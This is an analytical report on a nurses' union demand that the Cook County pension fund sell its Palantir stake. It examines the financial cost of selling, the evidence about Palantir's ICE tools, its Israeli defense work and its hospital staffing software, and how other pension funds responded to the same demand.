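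The teachers' fund shows that an Illinois public pension board can divest under the state's fiduciary law. It is a less useful guide to whether the Cook County fund should sell Palantir, because trustees can make a financial case against fossil fuels by arguing that the whole industry will shrink as the world moves to other sources of energy. Coverage of the rally doesn't report anyone making a comparable forecast about Palantir.

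### What a sale would cost

The $28 million stake is about 0.19% of the $14.8 billion fund. If the fund sold the shares, it would replace them with other investments of the same value, so its gain or loss from selling would depend on how Palantir performed afterwards compared with those investments.

If Palantir then beat the replacements by 50 percentage points, the fund would have $14 million less than if it had kept the shares. It would have $14 million more if Palantir trailed by the same margin. That amount is a little under 0.1% of the fund's assets. By comparison, a 1% change in the whole portfolio is worth $148 million.

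The fund can lose at most the $28 million it has in Palantir if it keeps the shares, but it could miss out on more than that by selling them. If Palantir tripled while the investments that replaced it stayed flat, the fund would forgo $56 million, or almost 0.4% of its assets. That would embarrass the trustees who had voted to sell, although the county, not the members, would have to cover it.

These estimates all depend on the union's $28 million figure, whose date is uncertain. MarketBeat's numbers for IMRF imply a share price of about $178 at the end of 2025. If the union's figure used that price, each $10 change in the share price since then has changed the stake's value by about $1.6 million. At $130 a share, the stake would be worth roughly $20 million, and the estimates would fall in proportion.

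The trading costs would be trivial, about $3,200 for 158,000 shares at an assumed commission of two cents a share. The consultant's report, the legal advice and any higher fee for a customized index account would cost more, and could well be the largest certain expense of the process.

So the trustees cannot plausibly reject the demand by arguing that selling one stock would damage the fund. The more serious financial worry is that more demands will follow. Protesters at the state board already want it to drop Motorola as well as Palantir, and organizers invited them to join actions in October against Howmet Aerospace, which makes parts for the F-35 fighter jet, Lamkin reports. A board that sold Palantir because some members found its business abhorrent would have to explain to other members why it was keeping the companies they objected to. Each sale might cost as little as this one, but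 enough sales would affect the fund's returns and diversification. The trustees could limit this with a written rule on which kinds of conduct justify an exclusion, and they would have to agree on it before they knew which companies it would exclude.

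## Palantir's work for immigration agencies and the Israeli military

Trustees who wanted to write such a rule would first have to determine what Palantir has done. The public evidence is fairly detailed on its work for ICE but limited on its work for the Israeli military.

### What ELITE does

The most specific charge from National Nurses United concerns ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which the union describes as an application that "identifies people for arrest using, in part, improperly obtained Medicaid data." AFSC dates the tool to September 2025. Most of the public detail comes from *‘ELITE’*, a January 2026 report by the technology news site 404 Media, which had obtained an ICE official's sworn testimony and internal ICE material, including a user guide.

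ICE often knows whom it wants to deport but not where the person lives. ELITE collects addresses from sources that can include the Department of Health and Human Services, a commercial database called CLEAR, and the agency that handles visas and green cards. It gives each address a confidence score from 0 to 100, based on its source and how recent it is. One example in the user guide scores 98.95 and another 77.25, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

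If a man gave the immigration authorities one address in 2022 and a clinic another last month, the clinic's address would probably score higher, and agents would try it first. This is why health records are useful to ICE even when they contain no medical information.

The system shows people as points on a map. An officer can select one of them, or draw a boundary around a neighborhood-sized area and get a list of the people inside it, Biometric Update reported. Selecting a person opens a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth, address and Alien Number, the unique number the government gives each immigrant. The officer also sees the source of the address and its score, which helps the officer decide whether to visit.

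Every ICE deportation officer's phone comes with Palantir's ELITE app, according to five ICE officials interviewed for *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). One officer from the agency's recent hiring surge said that new recruits could open it before their background checks were finished. Loftus reported that ICE never published the privacy assessment the law requires for such a tool. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, responded to his questions.

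Palantir disputes claims about the tool's purpose, most fully in a March 6 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Palantir, 2026). The company wrote that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and is not meant to pick out places where many possible detainees live.

In its rebuttal, EFF cited testimony in Oregon that agents use ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps. It also cited an instruction in the user guide for "Special Operations," which tells operators to turn off the filters and display every target in the dataset. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that officers have used the tool to look for "target rich" areas.

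EFF has the better evidence on this point. Palantir can speak to what it designed the tool for, but an ICE official under oath is a better witness to how ICE uses it. The software also lets users draw a boundary around a neighborhood. It is still unclear how common such sweeps are. AFSC names one operation planned with the help of ELITE, which led to more than 30 arrests in Oregon in October 2025.

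Homeland Security describes ELITE in even milder terms, which are hard to reconcile with a map of deportation targets. As Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues explain, the department calls ELITE a source of "normalized address data" (addresses in a standard format) and says it should not be a "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. This keeps ELITE out of the government's "high impact" category of AI, so the department does not have to follow that category's risk management rules.

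The department may mean that an officer always makes the final decision. Palantir similarly describes its role as "data integration" and writes that the data helps officers see whether a court order or a person's legal status prevents removal. Officers make the arrests, but the software influences which homes they visit. According to AFSC, ICE official Matthew Elliston credited Palantir's technology with raising the agency's success rate in locating targets from about 27% to just under 80%. AFSC gives no method for that comparison. If the comparison is even roughly right, Palantir makes ICE much better at finding people, and the nurses' basic complaint about ICE is sound.

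### The Medicaid data

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and many patients at public hospitals like the county's depend on it. Patients who don't give Medicaid a current address may miss notices and lose coverage.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* describes a lawsuit that twenty-one states, including Illinois, and the District of Columbia filed on July 1, 2025. The states alleged that in early June the federal agency that runs Medicaid had secretly given Homeland Security patients' names, addresses, Medicaid numbers and immigration status. Eight days after the states sued, the health department and ICE signed an agreement that gave ICE direct access to databases covering more than 78 million people.

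On August 12, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria barred Homeland Security from using the suing states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. He found that the agencies had not properly considered the consequences before dropping a long-standing policy against sharing data for that purpose. He did not find the sharing itself illegal, and noted that several laws seemed to allow it.

The agencies then explained their reasons, and on December 29 the judge let them share basic information. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data* lists the six permitted items as citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID. The new order took effect on January 6, 2026.

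The government broke the restriction on ICE's access to Medicaid data almost immediately. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), an NPR report, describes a file that Medicaid officials sent to ICE on January 7, with data on millions of people, including some in the country legally. Another file, about refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. ICE shared the file on millions of people with Palantir, but this became public only on July 16, in a court filing by the states.

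By then the government had agreed, at a hearing on April 30, to stop using 22 states' Medicaid data until the judge clarified his order (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). The judge paused the sharing in late May, but Medicaid officials mistakenly sent ICE the January file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. An ICE section chief, Alberto Briseno, told the court that staff had deleted this second copy and had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the original. Briseno wrote that ICE would delete any more copies it found, but could not be sure it had found every version.

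NHPR also published Palantir's reply, in which the company said that customers "control their own data and manage access to that data" and that its employees see a dataset only to help the customer integrate and analyze it. Palantir confirmed that it had deleted the January file on the government's instructions. The government's lawyers told the states that ICE had sent the data over a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer in the chat.

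The union is right that ICE obtained Medicaid data improperly and gave it to Palantir. Its claim about ELITE goes further. ELITE does use addresses from the health department, but the filings that NHPR describes do not establish that the January file was loaded into the tool, or that an agent found anyone with it. Deleting the file from a chat does not rule this out, because that would not remove information someone had already loaded into another system. Some of the Medicaid addresses in ELITE may be there legally under the December order.

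From August 2025 until early January 2026, a court order barred ICE from using Medicaid data from the states that sued, including Oregon. ICE used ELITE in Oregon in October, and EFF writes that the tool drew on federal health department information there, "such as Medicaid data." If that information included Oregon patients' Medicaid addresses, ICE was violating the order. But the addresses could instead have come from the department's programs for refugees and for children who arrive without their parents.

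Palantir's answer about who controls the data probably describes its contracts accurately, and it puts the legal responsibility mainly on ICE. It is a weaker answer to the nurses, who object that Palantir makes the data so easy to act on. The company also denies building a "master database" of Americans and says it keeps each customer's system separate. EFF replied that it never accused Palantir of building one. It is concerned that an agent can search many databases from one screen, which may feel to the agent much like searching a single database.

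On September 3, a week after the rally, the judge ruled that immigration authorities could not have Medicaid data on people with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* in Becker's. He was also doubtful about sharing data on people with temporary protection from deportation, including those brought to the country as children, and told the two sides to negotiate. The pause on using Illinois patients' data was therefore probably still in force when the nurses rallied on Madison Street.

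### ImmigrationOS and the larger contracts

ICE ordered ImmigrationOS (Immigration Lifecycle Operating System) from Palantir in April 2025. It agreed to pay $30 million and wanted a prototype by September 25, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the system is meant to help ICE identify and arrest the people it most wants to remove, such as gang members and people who have overstayed a visa. It is also meant to track people who leave the country on their own, in "near real-time," and to make deportations easier to organize.

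ICE added this work to an existing Palantir contract without inviting other bids, arguing that the need was urgent and only Palantir could meet it. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues see a risk of circular reasoning. If earlier purchases have made ICE dependent on Palantir, the agency can use that dependence to justify the next purchase.

They also consider the contractual link between ImmigrationOS and ELITE unresolved. Palantir's March letter partly resolves the question. The company wrote that ICE uses ELITE as part of a recent "pilot project," almost certainly ImmigrationOS, since Fortune (2025) also describes the $30 million contract as a pilot. The contracts themselves would be better evidence. The legal group Just Futures Law has sued for copies, along with ICE's communications with the company, 404 Media reported.

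An undated notice on the contracting site OrangeSlices AI describes what looks like a second award of about $30 million, to license and maintain a version of ImmigrationOS that ICE was already deploying. If so, the system has cost about twice as much as the union's releases suggest.

The union also cites two much larger agreements, and both figures need careful reading. It wrote that Homeland Security and Palantir "signed a $1 billion contract" in February 2026. Harrison describes it more precisely as a five-year agreement worth up to $1 billion. That amount is a ceiling on the department's total orders. Such an agreement usually commits the department to far less, and Palantir earns money only on what the department orders.

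The same is true of the Defense Department agreement, which the union values at $10 billion. AFSC describes it as an Army agreement worth up to nearly $10 billion between 2025 and 2035, combining 75 Palantir contracts that cover supply chains, soldiers' records and Maven, a system that helps the military find targets in drone footage and other data. AFSC is on the union's side, but its account does not match the union's statement that the agreement was for sharing data "across federal agencies, enabling unprecedented surveillance power."

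By AFSC's count, ICE awarded Palantir $435 million between 2011 and June 2026, and the Defense Department has awarded it more than $2.67 billion since 2008. Palantir's revenue from the whole US government was $570 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, which is more than AFSC's fifteen-year total for ICE.

These figures also suggest that the union's total for federal funding, $2.5 billion from 2009 to 2025, is too low. At its late-2025 pace, Palantir would earn nearly that much in a year. Public spending records probably omit much of its work, such as classified contracts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that new federal contracts in those records reached a monthly high of $128 million in September 2025. Three months at that rate would total $384 million, less than Palantir would earn in a quarter at its late-2025 pace.

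ICE matters much more to Palantir's reputation than to its income. If Homeland Security used the full $1 billion over five years, it would pay Palantir $200 million a year. Palantir's sales in the last quarter of 2025 were $1.41 billion, or about $5.6 billion at an annual rate, so the agreement would bring in less than 4% of that. Palantir could therefore drop ICE without doing its shareholders much direct harm, and a trustee can't easily argue that losing the work is a big financial risk.

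### The 500 babies and 6,000 children

Harrison reports the union's claim that Palantir's technology "enabled" the detention of 500 babies and 6,000 children. National Nurses United gave no source for either number in its release after the protests. Even if both numbers are accurate, the claim that Palantir's technology enabled the detentions would require separate evidence.

That evidence is weakest for CBP. Palantir wrote in its March letter that it has no contracts with CBP and provides it with no services, though it would consider working for the agency in future. EFF, which disagrees with most of the letter, accepts that the available evidence supports this claim. AFSC reports that a US official confirmed in September 2025 that Maven, which belongs to the Defense Department, had supported CBP operations, so Palantir's software could have reached CBP without a contract between them. AFSC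 does not connect this use to the detention of any child.

ICE is a Palantir customer, and ELITE could lead to a child's detention if, for example, agents go to an address to arrest a father and detain the whole family. But ICE also arrests people on the street or when they come in for appointments, and some of those arrests may involve no Palantir software. If ELITE dates from September 2025, it also played no part in roughly the first seven months of detentions in the union's count, though ICE had Palantir's older case management system throughout that time.

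AFSC accuses ICE of using this older system during President Trump's first term to find and arrest relatives who came forward about children who had crossed the border alone. By AFSC's account, ICE arrested hundreds of people this way, and the children spent longer in custody as a result. A factsheet from AFSC (2026) lists among its sources what appears to be a government plan for the operation, posted online by Mijente, another member of the Purge Palantir coalition. The operation is the clearest connection between Palantir's software and children in custody, but those children are not among the 6,000.

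ICE could in principle settle the question by checking whether an officer had looked up the family in ELITE before each detention of a child, since Palantir says that its platforms keep a permanent log of everything users do. The union's release includes no such comparison. Palantir equips an agency that detains children, and some of those detentions probably began with the company's software. But the union's figures do not support blaming Palantir for all of them, which Elizabeth came close to doing at the rally.

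### The Israeli Ministry of Defense

Palantir has openly supported Israel. In October 2023 it ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times with the words "Palantir stands with Israel," according to AFSC. Its board met in Tel Aviv in January 2024, and the company announced a "strategic partnership" with Israel's Ministry of Defense to help the "war effort," so the union is correct that the partnership exists. AFSC adds that Palantir had supplied some Israeli agencies since 2014, on a much smaller scale.

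Much less is public about what the software does there. AFSC lists Gotham, Foundry, the Artificial Intelligence Platform and a mapping product called GAIA. These are general tools that an army could use to plan fuel deliveries or to choose what to bomb, so the list doesn't show how they are used.

AFSC, citing a biography of Alex Karp, reports that Israel also used Palantir's technology in several raids in Gaza that freed hostages and in its September 2024 attack in Lebanon with exploding pagers and radios. That attack killed dozens of people, including at least a dozen unarmed civilians, and wounded thousands. AFSC also reports that Karp publicly acknowledged the company's part in killing Palestinians, whom he described as "mostly terrorists." If that account is fair, nobody can defend the partnership as purely logistical.

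In the union's release, a speaker for the US Campaign for Palestinian Rights made the most serious allegation, that Palantir helps select people in Gaza for Israel to kill. Critics usually point to the systems Lavender and The Gospel, which use AI to generate targets. Palantir denies involvement in either, while saying it is proud to support Israeli defense in "other programs and contexts." AFSC argues that this leaves open a role in a third system, Where's Daddy, which Israel used to track people to their homes before bombing them. Palantir has not denied such a role, but AFSC offers no positive evidence of one.

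AFSC's profile does not support Elizabeth's charge about children killed in Gaza, because it does not link the software to any particular strike there, let alone to thousands of deaths. The union words its criticism more carefully, saying that Palantir supports the war effort and that Israeli human rights organizations, genocide scholars and a United Nations committee have concluded that the war is a genocide. Some investors sold their shares over a narrower concern, that the work might put them at risk of breaching humanitarian law.

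Palantir wrote in its March letter, which is mainly about immigration, that several years ago it began building the principles of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, into its defense software without waiting for customers to require it. It did not explain how those features work or say whether the Israeli military uses them. The company wrote that it regularly meets institutional investors who have questions, so the Cook County trustees could ask. They might not learn much, since Palantir also wrote that it would keep to its human rights commitments "even if we are unable to publicly report on the specifics."

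## Palantir's software in hospitals

National Nurses United also argues that hospitals use Palantir's software to decide how many nurses work each shift, and that this leaves units short of staff.

### How the software works

Hospitals use this kind of software to estimate how many patients a unit will have, match patients to beds and work out how many nurses the unit needs. Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital system based in Ohio, developed a "Virtual Command Center" with Palantir to forecast free beds, patient demand and staffing. According to Cleveland Clinic, one of its nursing directors said staffing previously required phone calls at all hours and ad hoc meetings.

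The software forecasts a unit's patient count mostly by adding expected arrivals and subtracting expected departures. Suppose a unit has 24 patients at noon. Using past records, the software predicts that six will go home by evening and seven will arrive from the emergency room, surgery or other hospitals, which makes 25. If the hospital wants one nurse for every five patients, the software proposes five nurses for the night.

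If two of the six patients are too sick to go home, the unit has 27 patients, and the hospital's own rule calls for six nurses. Only five are scheduled, so two of them must each take a sixth patient. The effect of an error depends on whether it changes the number of nurses required. A 26th patient would require a sixth nurse, but a unit that expected 25 patients and got 21 would still need five.

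A forecast that is right on average can also leave a unit short. If the real number of patients is equally likely to be anything from 22 to 28, a unit that always schedules five nurses will have too few on about three nights in seven. A cautious manager would schedule a sixth nurse, even though the unit won't need one on many nights. The hospital chooses how much spare staffing to pay for and how many patients each nurse should have. It can therefore understaff its units even with very accurate software, or make up for poor software by hiring more nurses.

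Bed assignment can also fail when a free bed is the wrong kind. Jennifer Lloyd, a nurse in San Luis Obispo, California, told Gazetteer SF (*Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’*, 2026) that Palantir's software often puts patients in infection rooms they don't need, leaving none for patients who do. Lloyd works in primary care and did not name a hospital where this had happened. Many nurses at the march she attended were unsure whether their hospitals used Palantir.

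### HCA's Timpani

HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the country, has 186 hospitals and uses a system called Timpani to schedule nurses at many of them. HCA began working on Timpani with Palantir in January 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) reported that about 7,000 staff used Timpani every day and that the company expected it to reach more than 100 sites by the end of 2025. The American Medical Association's undated *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* says Timpani is in nearly 80 hospitals.

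Each nurse has a profile listing the roles they can fill and the days they would like off. Timpani combines these profiles with a forecast of patient numbers and the hospital's scheduling rules, then compares millions of possible schedules to find the one that fits best. HCA Healthcare has described the method as "a rules-based logic algorithm," which suggests that people wrote the rules. The patient forecast may still come from a model trained on past admissions.

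HCA says its staff developed Timpani in collaboration with Palantir. *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a campaign factsheet from Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, credits Palantir with designing it. Both accounts could be roughly true, since Palantir's engineers usually work with customers to adapt its software. HCA staff presented Timpani at Palantir's customer conference in June 2023, so Palantir was more than a minor supplier.

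In August, National Nurses United made its most serious claim, that the system removes local managers from staffing decisions and replaces them with "an anonymous office in Nashville," where HCA has its headquarters. In HCA's published accounts, however, a manager reviews each schedule after the software produces it, although the head of product development for Timpani does work in Nashville. Chesaney Leach, a nursing director at an HCA hospital in Tennessee, promised her staff that she would check the schedules for machine errors.

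HCA's version is more specific and identifies people who review the schedules, but it doesn't fully answer the union because those reviewers may not have the power to add a nurse. If HCA's headquarters in Nashville sets the number of nurses per patient and local managers can only change which nurses work, then headquarters has made the decision that matters most to the nurses. HCA does not explain in its accounts who sets that number or whether a manager needs permission to exceed it. The union represents more than 10,000 nurses at 19 HCA hospitals, so its members could record how often managers ask for an extra nurse and who turns them down.

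*AI Comes for Nursing*, a report by Wells and Park (2026) for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a fictional nurse called Susan who spends a week looking for anyone able to override the scheduling system. Wells and Park based her on the combined experiences of real nurses, so the story suggests that some nurses have had this problem, but it can't establish that it happened with Timpani.

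The union also says Timpani and HCA Inspire are the same thing, which appears to be a mistake. HCA Inspire is a phone app for staff, and Timpani's mobile version "lives on" it, according to HCA's magazine. A hospital could therefore use the app without using Timpani to build its schedules. HCA says Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, where nurses protested on the same day as those in Chicago, does this.

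Rebecca Speas, a nurse in Mission's cardiac unit, had a reasonable basis for doubting HCA's claim that the hospital doesn't use Timpani. She said the name Timpani appears when the hospital's software updates or shows an error message, according to Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital* (2026). The two products may share some code. Speas also said that Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" and ignores nurses' specialized training. If HCA is right, she must have heard this from nurses elsewhere.

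A Mission spokesperson, Nancy Lindell, replied that the union "inaccurately describes" Timpani. She said that nurses helped create it and that it "does not independently make scheduling decisions or use patient data." The claim about patient data needs some qualification, because Timpani takes expected patient demand into account, and a hospital can only forecast that from information about its patients. Lindell may have meant that the system uses totals, without names or medical records.

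Even if the skeleton crews are real, HCA may be more to blame than Palantir. National Nurses United wrote in *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) that nurses have protested staffing cuts at HCA for years. HCA could set low staffing targets with any software or a spreadsheet. It is fair to worry that software might make low targets easier to enforce across many hospitals at once, but the union has not shown that staffing fell where HCA introduced Timpani. In December, nurses from HCA hospitals planned a protest in Tampa and claimed that the purpose of the software was to cut staffing, WGCU reported in *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

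### MaineHealth

MaineHealth, a nonprofit hospital system in Maine and New Hampshire, uses Palantir's software to challenge insurers' refusals to pay for treatments or approve them in advance. In a July 22 statement, MaineHealth (2026) said the software looks for patterns in these denials and compares them with the insurers' own policies, so that the hospital system can challenge wrongful denials faster. It said this has helped overturn denials for thousands of patients. It also said that the tool has no other function and plays no part in clinical decisions, and that Palantir does not own or control the data.

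Five weeks later, National Nurses United wrote that MaineHealth had "refused to disclose the extent of the hospital's cooperation with Palantir." That is too strong, because the July statement described the extent. The union had also described the contract's basic purpose, automating communications with insurance companies, in *MaineHealth management refuses to cut ties with Palantir*, published before the July 23 rally in Portland.

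The union's narrower complaint, that MaineHealth has refused repeated requests for the contract itself, is better. A public statement can accurately describe what a tool does and still leave out what the supplier is allowed to do with the data. Nurses had been asking for more information since at least the spring. One of them, Andrew Gesler, told a press conference that he was frustrated by the lack of it and worried about patients' data, the Bangor Daily News (2026) reported.

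New York City's public hospitals had a contract that allowed Palantir to strip names and other identifying details from patient records and use the remaining data "for purposes other than research," according to Popular Democracy and AFSC. The two groups suspect that this clause is standard. MaineHealth says it keeps full control over how anyone uses its data, which would seem to rule out such a clause. It could prove this by publishing the relevant page of its contract.

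Some nurses fear that Palantir will pass hospital records to ICE. The Medicaid files that reached ICE came from a federal agency. Neither MaineHealth's statement nor the union's releases describe a hospital's records reaching ICE through Palantir.

### "One-fifth of U.S. hospital beds"

In its August release, National Nurses United stated as fact that Palantir "manages more than one-fifth of U.S. hospital beds." Its April release attributed the number to a Palantir executive, who claimed that the company's software was managing 21% of beds by August 2024. Popular Democracy and AFSC also credit company executives, and cite an April 2025 Forbes article about a trade secrets lawsuit. A summary of that article, Best of AI's *Palantir Sues Y Combinator Startup Guardian AI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* (2025), repeats the 21% figure and the August 2024 date.

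The number came from Palantir, which had an interest in looking big, and was two years old when the nurses rallied. The union also had a reason to repeat it, since a larger share makes the company look more threatening. None of these publications explains what "manages" means.

It could mean that the software helps assign patients to those beds, or only that the beds belong to hospitals that buy something from Palantir. Palantir's *AI for Hospitals* (2025) says the company's hospital products cover billing, clinical research and data analysis as well as capacity and staffing. Under the broader meaning, every bed at MaineHealth would count today, although the software there deals only with insurance denials.

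The broad meaning is more likely. HCA aimed to have Timpani in 40 hospitals by March 2024, so a narrow count that August would probably have left out most of the chain. Even a broad count is hard to reproduce. The hospital systems that Popular Democracy and AFSC name as customers have around 300 general hospitals, or about 5% of the roughly 6,000 in the United States. Those hospitals would need to be four times the average size to contain 21% of the beds. They are probably larger than average, but not by that much. The executive may have included customers missing from the list, which the two groups describe as incomplete.

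### Measured results

Hospitals and Palantir have published several figures on what the software achieves. Tampa General Hospital (2024) reported that stays for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became 30% shorter. Two months later, Palantir's chief revenue officer told investors that the company had helped the hospital "reduce patient length of stay by 30%," according to the transcript of Palantir's *PLTR Q2 2024 Earnings Call* (2024). He left out that the figure was for sepsis patients, so it sounded like a result for the whole hospital.

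Cleveland Clinic reported accepting 8% more transfers from other hospitals after it adopted Palantir's software, according to *Palantir poised for big healthcare expansion* in Becker's Hospital Review. Popular Democracy and AFSC, citing a newsletter called Daily Palantir, report that Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, claimed to have cut stays by 1.5 days.

These figures compare a hospital before and after it bought the software, which is a weak way to measure an effect. Tampa General and Cleveland Clinic both began working with Palantir in 2021, during the pandemic, when hospitals were unusually full and patients unusually sick, so some improvement was likely by 2023 or 2024 whatever software they used. To measure the software's effect, a study would need to compare them with similar hospitals that did not buy it.

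Sepsis results can also mislead because a tool that catches sepsis earlier will probably also catch milder cases that doctors would have missed. Those patients tend to recover quickly, so the average stay and the death rate fall even if nobody gets better care. This could also inflate the estimate in TechSpot's *A Florida hospital is using Palantir to catch sepsis earlier* (2026) that Tampa General's system has helped save 886 lives since August 2022. (The headline has 866.) Such an estimate depends on how many patients would have died without the tool, and counting milder cases will make that number too high.

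HCA says managers used to spend 10 to 20 hours a month on a schedule and now spend one. This is believable because building a schedule by hand is slow. HCA also says nurses who ask for a day off get it 98% of the time, but it does not give the earlier rate, so it is unclear whether this is an improvement. Neither figure is relevant to the union's complaint that there are too few nurses on a shift.

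Popular Democracy and AFSC cite the news site Democracy for Sale, which found that fewer than a quarter of 215 hospital trusts in England were actively using Palantir's platform at the end of 2024. On American staffing, the two groups quote National Nurses United's claim, given without figures, that Timpani creates "unsustainable and faulty schedules."

HCA is well placed to settle whether Timpani affects staffing and patient care, because it introduced the system in waves. For a couple of years, some of its hospitals had Timpani and others did not. A researcher could compare nurses per patient, overtime, patient falls and infections in the two groups. If staffing fell only in the hospitals with Timpani, the union would have a strong case against the software. If staffing fell everywhere, the union's complaint would be about HCA's budget, and if it fell nowhere, the complaint would have little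 basis.

Coverage of the August protests included no reply from Palantir to the staffing complaint, but its hospital team has long presented nurses as partners. Jeremy David, one of the team's leaders, said in 2023 that "if you treat nurses and patients like widgets, you're going to lose."

### Does Cook County Health use Palantir?

There is no public sign that Cook County Health is a Palantir customer. Popular Democracy and AFSC do not name it among the hospital systems that use the company's software. National Nurses United would have had good reason to mention any contract at a hospital whose nurses were rallying, but it did not mention one in its August release. Elizabeth, a county nurse, did not mention one in her published remarks either.

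On this evidence, the Chicago demand was about the pension fund's investments, and the complaints about staffing software came from nurses at other employers. That weakens the link between the two parts of the union's case. The retirement board has no say over what software a hospital buys, and selling the shares would not change schedules at HCA.

Cook County Health could still have a contract with Palantir that isn't publicly known. New York City's public hospitals had paid Palantir nearly $4 million since 2023 before the public learned of it in February 2026, when The Intercept (2026) reported on documents that AFSC had obtained through a records request. The software scanned patients' health notes to find services that the hospitals could bill to Medicaid and other public programs. Cook County Health also treats many Medicaid patients and could benefit from similar software. It is a public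 body, so the nurses could request its contracts under the state's public records law.

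## How other pension funds answered the same demand

Before the nurses asked the Cook County fund to sell its Palantir shares, campaigners had made the same demand of public funds in New Jersey, New York and Illinois. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that any of those funds had sold in response. Several European investors did sell, although the Dutch pension fund ABP, which had one of the largest stakes, never clearly said why.

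### New Jersey

New Jersey has close to the same share of its pension assets in Palantir as Cook County. Representative Robert Menendez (2026) wrote to the State Investment Council in February that the state's Common Pension Fund D owned 777,067 Palantir shares at the end of 2025, worth over $138 million. That was about 0.17% of the state's $79.7 billion in pension assets, compared with 0.19% in Cook County.

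The New Jersey campaign was well under way before the Chicago rally. More than 150 people marched in Newark in September 2025, and dozens of activists spoke at the council's meeting in January 2026, as Nieto-Munoz (2026) reported in *Activists want NJ pension fund to drop tech firm over ICE ties*. Haliema Twam of the Palestinian American Community Center asked the council to find investments that would do "well enough and keep our hands clean." Another speaker, Dylan Washington, argued that New Jersey already limits how far its police can help immigration agents and should apply the same principle to its pension money.

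The council's chair, Deepak Raj, thanked the speakers and told them, "We don't have a response on that right away." The council took no action. At the same meeting, two members complained that nobody had consulted them about buying Israeli bonds, and Raj explained why the council rarely acts on a single investment. According to the New Jersey State Investment Council's *Minutes of the Annual Meeting* (2026), he said the council makes policy and the director of the state's Division of Investment, who has a fiduciary duty, picks the investments. The activists were therefore asking for a decision that the council normally leaves to the director, though it could have adopted a policy that ruled out Palantir.

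Members of the public raised Palantir again in April, but the council's *Minutes of the Regular Meeting* (2026) record no vote on it. The council's July *Agenda for Regular Meeting* (2026) had no item on the company either.

The Communications Workers of America, whose District 1 has roughly 70,000 members in New Jersey, joined the campaign later in the year. District 1 called the pension money "deferred wages, not the state's speculative capital." The idea is that pension money is pay that public workers have already earned, so the state should not use it against them or their neighbors.

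The union's argument is a good one against a state that treats a pension fund as its own money, but it is less help in deciding whether to sell one stock. Like the Cook County nurses, these workers are owed the same pension however Palantir performs. Every other member also has deferred wages in the fund, including any police officer who approves of ICE. The argument gives no way to choose between that officer's wishes and those of a member who wants to sell, except to ask all the members.

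The union also made a financial case. It wrote that Palantir's shares are far too expensive for the company's revenue, that the price "lurches on single headlines," and that lawsuits or politics could disrupt its government contracts. The price does move a lot. New Jersey's 704,071 shares were worth $82.1 million at the end of June 2026 and $131.7 million at the end of September, according to HoldingsIntel, a site that compiles investors' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The fund had not bought or sold any in between.

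A stock that rises 60% in three months is risky, but such a rise might also make a director hesitate to sell. In the spring of 2024, New Jersey sold about 360,000 Palantir shares at roughly $25 each, or $9 million in all. By the end of September 2026, those shares would have been worth about $67 million. The fund also cut its holding by 10% in the spring of 2026. That cut looks like ordinary portfolio management, since a director who accepted the campaigners' case would have had no reason to keep the other 90%.

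CWA District 1's best evidence is New Jersey's treatment of GEO Group, the private prison company that runs the Delaney Hall detention center in Newark. The union says that the state sold its GEO investment in June 2026 and that the Treasury said financial concerns had changed the company's risk profile. The union argues that the same reasoning applies to Palantir.

The comparison with Palantir is limited. New Jersey sold a little over $800,000 of GEO's corporate bonds, according to The Jersey Bee's *New Jersey’s public worker pension fund sold Geo Group Inc. corporate bonds*, which is less than 1% of the value of its Palantir stake. GEO's business is also detention, while ICE provides only a small part of Palantir's revenue. A financial problem with detention contracts could seriously damage GEO but have little effect on Palantir.

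New Jersey had sold its stake in GEO once before, in 2018. The fund checked the $1.3 million holding against its environmental, social and governance (ESG) values, and a Treasury spokesperson said it was not "consistent with our fiduciary responsibility," according to Chief Investment Officer's *New Jersey Pension Fund Axes Stake in Private Prison Contractor*. The fund later invested in GEO again, and State Assemblyman Danielsen wrote to ask how that had happened, Explore New Jersey reported. New Jersey's experience suggests the Chicago nurses should also have asked for a ban on buying Palantir shares again.

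### New Jersey's exclusions and the bill on surveillance companies

The state already keeps its pension fund out of companies with financial ties to Russia or Iran and companies that boycott Israel. Activists cite these exclusions as proof that the fund can avoid a company for political reasons, but Nieto-Munoz describes them as restrictions the fund was forced to adopt. A director who sells because the law requires it does not need a financial reason, much as the Cook County trustees could rely on official findings about Sudan. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that the director could avoid a company without an order from the legislature.

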